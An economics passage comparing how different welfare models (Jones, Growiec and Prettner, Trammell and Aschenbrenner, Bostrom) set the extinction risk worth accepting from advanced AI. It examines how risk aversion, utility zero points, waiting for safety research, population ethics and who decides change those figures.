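Suppose a planner thinks γ is equally likely to be 1.01 or 2. The average γ is about 1.5, which gives a tolerable risk of 10 per cent in Jones's equation. But the tolerable risk is 35 per cent at 1.01 and 4.9 per cent at 2, and the average of these is 20 per cent. The two results differ because the tolerable risk falls steeply just above 1 and then levels off, so a low γ raises the average by more than a high γ reduces it. If the actual risk were 15 per cent, the planner would refuse the gamble using the average γ and accept it using the average tolerable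 risk.

A median avoids this problem because a higher γ always means a lower tolerable risk in Jones's equation, so the median γ gives the median tolerable risk. But a median ignores how much welfare is at stake at each value of γ. A planner who wants the highest expected welfare should average welfare with AI over the possible values of γ, do the same for welfare without it, and compare the two. That requires a common scale for utility across those values, which the CRRA formula does not provide.

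With a single γ, measuring consumption in dollars instead of in units of today's average multiplies all utilities by the same amount, so the tolerable risk doesn't change. With two values of γ, it multiplies one set of utilities by much more than the other. The choice of unit alone then raises the planner's tolerable risk from 23 per cent, in units of today's average, to 35 per cent, in dollars.

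The formula sets the value of an extra unit of consumption to 1 when consumption is 1, whatever γ is. The choice of units therefore determines the income at which an extra dollar has the same value under two different values of γ. Hammitt explains that two utility functions with different curvature can give an extra dollar the same value at no more than one income, and can give the same level of utility at no more than two. The next table applies different ways of matching the functions to the same planner, who is undecided between γ = 1.01 and γ = 2.

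| How the planner matches the two scales | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| An extra dollar has equal value at $1 a year | 35% |
| An extra dollar has equal value at $10,000 a year | 31% |
| An extra dollar has equal value at $40,000 a year | 23% |
| An extra dollar has equal value at $2 million a year | 6% |
| Death is worth 0 and a year of infinite consumption is worth 1 | 8% |

Economists use methods like these to compare how well off people are. Some assume that everyone is equally well off in a very good situation and equally badly off in a very bad one, as in the last row. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber propose choosing an income, such as the poverty line, at which people are treated as equally well off and an extra dollar is worth the same to each. Each method is defensible, but observing people's behaviour could not show which is right. Jones's model naturally starts from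 today's consumption, because he measures the value of life there, but convenience is the only reason to compare different values of γ at that point.

If γ is 0.8 or less, the planner's total welfare with 10 per cent growth is infinite, whatever scale she uses. If she gives such a value even a 1 per cent chance of being right, her expected welfare is infinite too, so she would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Several studies have produced values this low, including Chetty's average from labour supply before he allowed for spending linked to work. To get a sensible answer, she would have to give every such value zero probability.

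She could avoid scales by asking how likely it is that γ is low enough to justify the actual risk. An AI with a 10 per cent risk of extinction passes Jones's test if γ is below about 1.5, and one with a 5 per cent risk passes if γ is below about 2. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that γ is above 1.5, she would refuse the first AI. This rule gives equally likely values of γ the same weight, even if AI would bring enormous benefits at one and almost none at the other. Correcting for that difference would again require a common scale.

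## Other AI models: when the elasticity decides and when it does not

Even for a planner who is sure of γ, the tolerable risk depends on the level of consumption at which utility is zero. Jones sets that level so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Economists who set it differently get tolerable risks thousands of times smaller from the same γ. The value of γ matters much less in models where the gains from AI are extra years of life, or where society can wait until AI is safer.

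### Where utility is zero

Growiec and Prettner model an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions. In the April 2026 version of their paper, growth without it is 1.75 per cent a year. Their central case raises growth to 30 per cent, roughly the pace at which computing power has grown, and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. If extinction can happen only at the moment of takeover, she accepts a risk of 45 per cent at γ = 1, 0.28 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 0.001 per cent at γ = 2. (One passage gives 0.0028 per cent for γ = 1.5, but the paper's table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

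These numbers look odd beside Jones's. His planner accepts 10 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 4.9 per cent at γ = 2 for growth of only 10 per cent. The explanation is the utility function, which is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

This function has the same curvature as Jones's, but it equals zero when c is 1. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, c, in multiples of a subsistence level below which people die. Their table implies that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That figure looks like annual consumption in dollars, in which case utility would be zero at one dollar a year.

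With this function, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, 430 years at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at γ = 2. Using Jones's figures of $40,000 a year and 40 remaining years, the value of a statistical life would be $17 million, $690 million and $75 billion respectively. A worker with γ = 1.5 would want about $690 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, compared with $10 under the $10 million value of a statistical life that Jones takes from wage studies.

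The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates and changes only the zero point.

| γ | Zero at 1/47,000 of today's consumption | Zero at 1/100 of today's consumption | A year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

The choice of zero point hardly affects the tolerable risk under log utility (γ = 1), but at γ = 2 it changes that risk by a factor of almost 7,000, far more than any plausible change in γ would. A planner who takes the γ of 1.26 from surveys of life satisfaction would accept a 26 per cent risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, but 3.7 per cent with Growiec and Prettner's zero point.

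Setting zero utility at subsistence has the advantage that nobody's life counts as worse than death, as the poorest lives do in Jones's function when γ is 2. But Jones's function fits what Americans pay for safety. Only a γ of about 1.1 gives both a value of life of six years at $40,000 and zero utility at $400. With that γ and Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, the tolerable risk is 39 per cent. A γ of 1.5 or 2 misvalues life at one end of the income scale or the other. For a decision about incomes at and above today's American level, it seems better to get the value of life right at those incomes, so the last column of the table is more useful. The claim that almost no risk is tolerable at γ = 1.5 therefore depends on a value of life that nobody has observed.

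The same problem affects their other results. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner with γ = 1.5 adopts the AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. At 3 per cent discounting, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of total welfare, so the 196-year minimum is the tolerable risk expressed in years. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, the minimum falls to 63 years. At γ = 1 it is 42 years in their version and 34 with the value of six. It is disturbing that either planner would accept certain extinction within the lifetime of people now alive, and the discount rate is as much the reason as γ.

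Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population tolerates a higher immediate risk. Their table shows this for log utility, where lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 per cent raises the tolerable risk from 45 to 88 per cent. But at γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, in line with Jones's finding for AI that brings only consumption.

They also calculate that, if nobody can stop AI, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, even at γ = 1. Such a large sacrifice is easier to accept at 30 per cent growth, because people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level in seven years. Neither γ nor the zero point makes much difference to this result. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner would give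 up 80 per cent at γ = 1, 91 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 88 per cent at γ = 2. Real safety spending might not reduce risk that much, but the result gives people who disagree about γ a reason to agree on paying for safety.

### Paying more for safety as people get richer

In the models so far, society either takes a risk or refuses it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let a planner reduce the danger of new technology by giving up some consumption. They argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity's long-run survival more likely.

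Technology allows a maximum level of consumption A, which grows at a constant rate. The planner chooses the share x of it that people consume, and sacrifices the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for better detection of pandemics. The probability of catastrophe per year is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where α is positive and β is greater than both α and 1. More advanced technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. If α is 1 and β is 2, a doubling of A doubles the annual risk, and halving x then cuts it to a quarter.

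The planner lowers x until giving up another dollar would reduce utility by as much as the reduction in risk is worth. As people get richer, that dollar matters less to them, while the future she is protecting is worth at least as much as before, so she gives up a growing share of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury, and show that if marginal utility falls fast enough, the annual risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

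One can derive from their equations how γ affects the speed of that fall. Once people are rich enough that utility is near its ceiling, the annual risk changes in proportion to A raised to the power −(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1). The exponent is negative only if γ is above 1. The table assumes that α is 1 and β is 2. Its last two columns show the chance of an eventual catastrophe if the annual risk is now 0.1 per cent and has started to fall.

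| γ | Change in consumption when A doubles | Change in annual risk when A doubles | Chance of eventual catastrophe, technology growing 2% a year | Same, growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +32% | −13% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | +26% | −21% | 14% | 3% |
| 3 | +19% | −29% | 10% | 2% |

Catastrophe is eventually certain if γ is 1 or less. At γ = 1 the annual risk falls too slowly to prevent it, and below 1 the risk settles at a positive level.

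A high γ makes Jones's planner refuse a dangerous AI, but in this model it makes rich people willing to give up consumption for safety, so growth becomes safer. Faster growth also helps by shortening the dangerous period before humanity is rich. Permanently halting growth would leave the annual risk unchanged, and at 0.1 per cent a year the chance of surviving 700 years is about a half.

Which result applies to AI depends on the source of the danger. The argument for speed works if the risk depends on the technology people have at a given time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from developing something new. If each new technology is like an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner does not make them safer, and stopping avoids the later ones. Jones's single gamble on AI is a risk of this kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result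 also requires that all technology, including defences, accelerate equally and that the planner spend more on safety as society gets richer.

### When the main benefit is longer life

In Jones's model, halving the death rate made γ almost irrelevant once γ was above 2. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people now alive and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

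He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40

so the break-even risk is 97 per cent. Extra consumption plays no part in this, and γ does not appear. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

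Bostrom uses the CRRA formula, but applies it to total quality-adjusted life-years. Ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He takes a γ of 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35, from studies of how people value longer lives. This γ is not interchangeable with the one economists estimate from savings or taxes. With zero utility at death, a γ of 1 or more over life-years would make any risk of death unacceptable, as it did with Epstein–Zin preferences.

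The next table applies his formula to the choice between launching now and never launching. The last column also assumes, as he does, that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year and that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now.

| γ over life-years | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting and better years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 72% |
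| 0.26 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12% |

Within Bostrom's range, the curvature lowers the first set of figures by a few points and the second by up to 16, and discounting matters more. But there is some reason to doubt the range itself. Someone with a γ of 0.26 over life-years would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today to double her remaining life. Bostrom says that few people would accept a 50 per cent chance, and many would surely refuse at 40 or even 20 per cent. A person who would accept at most a 10 per cent chance for the same doubling would have a γ of about 0.85, and would accept a 41 per cent risk for 1,400 years of life.

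So attitudes to risk still matter when lives are longer, but the question becomes how much a thousand extra years are worth to someone who expects 40, instead of how much extra consumption is worth to rich people. There is even less evidence about the value of the extra years.

### Waiting for a safer AI

Like Jones's tolerable risk, Bostrom's 97 per cent applies only if the alternative is never to launch. If people can instead wait for safety research to reduce the risk, the drawback is that some of them die in the meantime.

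With no discounting, Bostrom finds that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the death rate now, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and s is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. With a death rate of 2.5 per cent and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this is 19 per cent. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, it is 3.4 per cent. The same people who would accept a 97 per cent risk if it were now or never would wait until it was below one in five, or below one in 25.

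The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much curvature adds to the wait before launch. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, with discounting and better years as before. People should wait 6.7 years if they value life-years equally, and 8.4 years with a γ of 0.26. The risk at launch is then about 25 and 21 per cent respectively. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the waits are 3.2 and 3.6 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 5 and 4 per cent. The faster research cuts the risk at launch by a factor of about five, a much larger change than the one from curvature.

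Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore favours moving quickly until one exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by shifting work to less careful developers or military programmes.

The option to wait also changes Jones's results. Bostrom notes that Houlden's summary of Jones explores such an extension, with ordinary growth without AI and safety gains from pausing and investment. A simple version takes Jones's single gamble, with growth of 2 per cent before launch and 10 per cent after it, and lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year. The planner should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the expected loss from extinction by more than the loss from going that year without AI.

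| γ | Highest risk accepted, now or never | Highest risk accepted today if it falls by 10% a year | Highest risk accepted today if it falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

With log utility, the acceptable extinction risk falls from one in three to about one in 17 if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The ratio between the risks acceptable at γ = 1 and γ = 3 also falls, from 19 to between 6 and 7. A planner who knows that waiting reduces the risk should refuse a 10 per cent risk today at any γ in the table.

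γ still affects how long she waits. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, she launches after about 12 years at γ = 1 and about 30 years at γ = 2. These waits would be shorter if AI also saved lives, because each year of delay would then cost more. They also assume that the risk keeps falling during a pause, which is doubtful if safety research depends on working with more advanced systems.

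### Consumption beyond anything observed

At 30 per cent growth, consumption rises about 20-fold in ten years and 400-fold in twenty. Every estimate of γ comes from people whose consumption is far below those levels. Growiec and Prettner themselves call applying the CRRA formula to extinction "uncharted territory", and warn that nobody knows how people's willingness to shift consumption over time relates to their prudence about the end of humanity.

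The table shows how much the extrapolation matters by keeping the formula up to ten times today's consumption and changing it after that. It uses Jones's model of a single gamble, for an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent and brings no other benefit.

| How extra consumption is valued above ten times today's level | γ = 1 up to that level | γ = 2 up to that level |
|---|---|---|
| The same γ continues | 36% | 4.9% |
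| Extra consumption is worth nothing | 12% | 4.2% |
| γ is 2 | 17% | 4.9% |
| γ is 1 | 36% | 8.3% |

If γ is 1, two-thirds of the tolerable risk comes from consumption above ten times today's level, a range for which there is no evidence. If γ is 2, almost all of it comes from consumption below that level, and even if utility becomes logarithmic above it, the tolerable risk rises only to 8.3 per cent. This is because an extra dollar at ten times today's consumption is worth only a hundredth as much as an extra dollar today, so a slower decline in value beyond that level adds little.

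Good evidence that γ is about 2 at American incomes and somewhat above them would therefore show that consumption alone cannot justify a risk of much more than 8 per cent at this growth rate. The one exception is infinite consumption, which would justify any risk short of certain extinction if utility eventually became logarithmic again. Equally good evidence that γ is about 1 would be less decisive, because the justifiable risk could still be anywhere between 12 and 36 per cent.

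The best reason to think the value of extra consumption might fall more slowly than the formula implies is that new kinds of goods appear. People in 1870 could not have bought antibiotics or a flight at any price, so a tenfold rise in their consumption of the goods then available would have been worth less than the tenfold rise that actually happened. The estimates from long-run trends in working hours and in the value of life already reflect some of this effect.

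### More people instead of richer people

Growth can also mean more people at the same standard of living. γ has nothing to say about the value of another person.

Growiec and Prettner write welfare in a general form in which the planner multiplies average utility by N^ν, where N is the population and ν is a number between 0 and 1. If ν is 1, she adds up everyone's utility, so twice as many people living equally good lives are twice as good. If ν is 0, she cares only about the average. Suppose that the only effect of AI is to double the population at once and for ever, with consumption per person unchanged. The tolerable risk is then

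δ* = 1 − 2^(−ν)

which is 50 per cent if ν is 1, 29 per cent if it is a half and zero if it is 0, whatever γ is.

If the population grows at the same rate with and without AI, that growth only lowers the effective discount rate, and Growiec and Prettner's results carry over. The difficulty arises when AI affects how many people there will be. A planner who maximizes total utility would then care more about numbers than about wealth, and might accept lives barely worth living if there were enough of them, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A planner who cares only about average utility could want fewer people. This disagreement is about ethics, so estimates of γ cannot settle it.

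### Extinction compared with ordinary deaths

Jones's planner treats the risk of extinction like any other risk of death. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a reason to separate the two. People who die can leave children, so a family or a society can outlive its members, but extinction leaves no descendants.

They show this by calculating how fast people should discount the future if their only reason to do so is that they might not be there to enjoy it. A selfish person discounts at the sum of her own annual risk of death and the annual risk of extinction, since both have the same effect on her. A family that counts the utility of all its descendants subtracts the birth rate from that sum, so if births balance deaths, only the risk of extinction is left. Suppose births and deaths each equal 1 per cent of the population a year and the annual risk of extinction is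 0.1 per cent. The selfish person then discounts by 1.1 per cent a year and the family by about 0.1 per cent.

This matters for the 25 per cent floor that Jones found when AI halves the death rate. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population stayed the same, a planner who added up utility year by year would see no gain from longer lives. The tolerable risk would then depend on consumption and γ again. So γ becomes unimportant only if the planner values a long life above two shorter ones or wants a larger population. Many people would disagree with the year-by-year planner, because most of us want to go on living and not just be replaced.

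People may also think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, because it would end human history and culture. A simple way to include this is to double the loss by adding a penalty as large as the welfare humanity would have without AI. In Jones's model, the tolerable risk then falls from 36 to 22 per cent at γ = 1 and from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent at γ = 2. If the death rate is halved, it falls from 29 to 17 per cent at γ = 2. Such a judgement can change the tolerable risk by about as much as the choice between γ = 2 and γ = 3.

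Growiec and Prettner suggest in the 2026 paper that a stronger fear of extinction would simply raise the discount rate. That does not work well for an immediate risk, because people who feared extinction more would accept more of it. In their table, raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 3 per cent more than triples the risk that a planner with γ = 1.5 accepts. The 2025 paper describes a similar paradox, in which a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Adding the penalty to the outcome itself avoids this problem.

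### Who takes the decision

In all these models, a planner acts for everybody. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. Such people may also feel that competitors leave them no choice. Growiec and Prettner therefore treat a γ of 1 or less partly as a description of how the decision might be made, and a γ above 1 as the better guide to what is good for people in general. With γ = 0.7 and their central growth and discount rates, a planner would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

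They note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, growth is 30 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent, a now-or-never gamble with a 10 per cent risk is acceptable if γ is below about 1.8, and one with a 25 per cent risk only if γ is below about 1.3. With Growiec and Prettner's zero point, the limits are about 1.16 and 1.07. But the three men's behaviour is weak evidence about their own γ, since they may expect to reduce the risk, believe others would build the AI anyway, or care about profit and fame as well as consumption.

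People also differ in what they stand to lose. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, then by his formula someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk is down to 48 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13 per cent. These two people could have the same γ, so no estimate of it would resolve their disagreement. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, but he notes that many old people would accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren.
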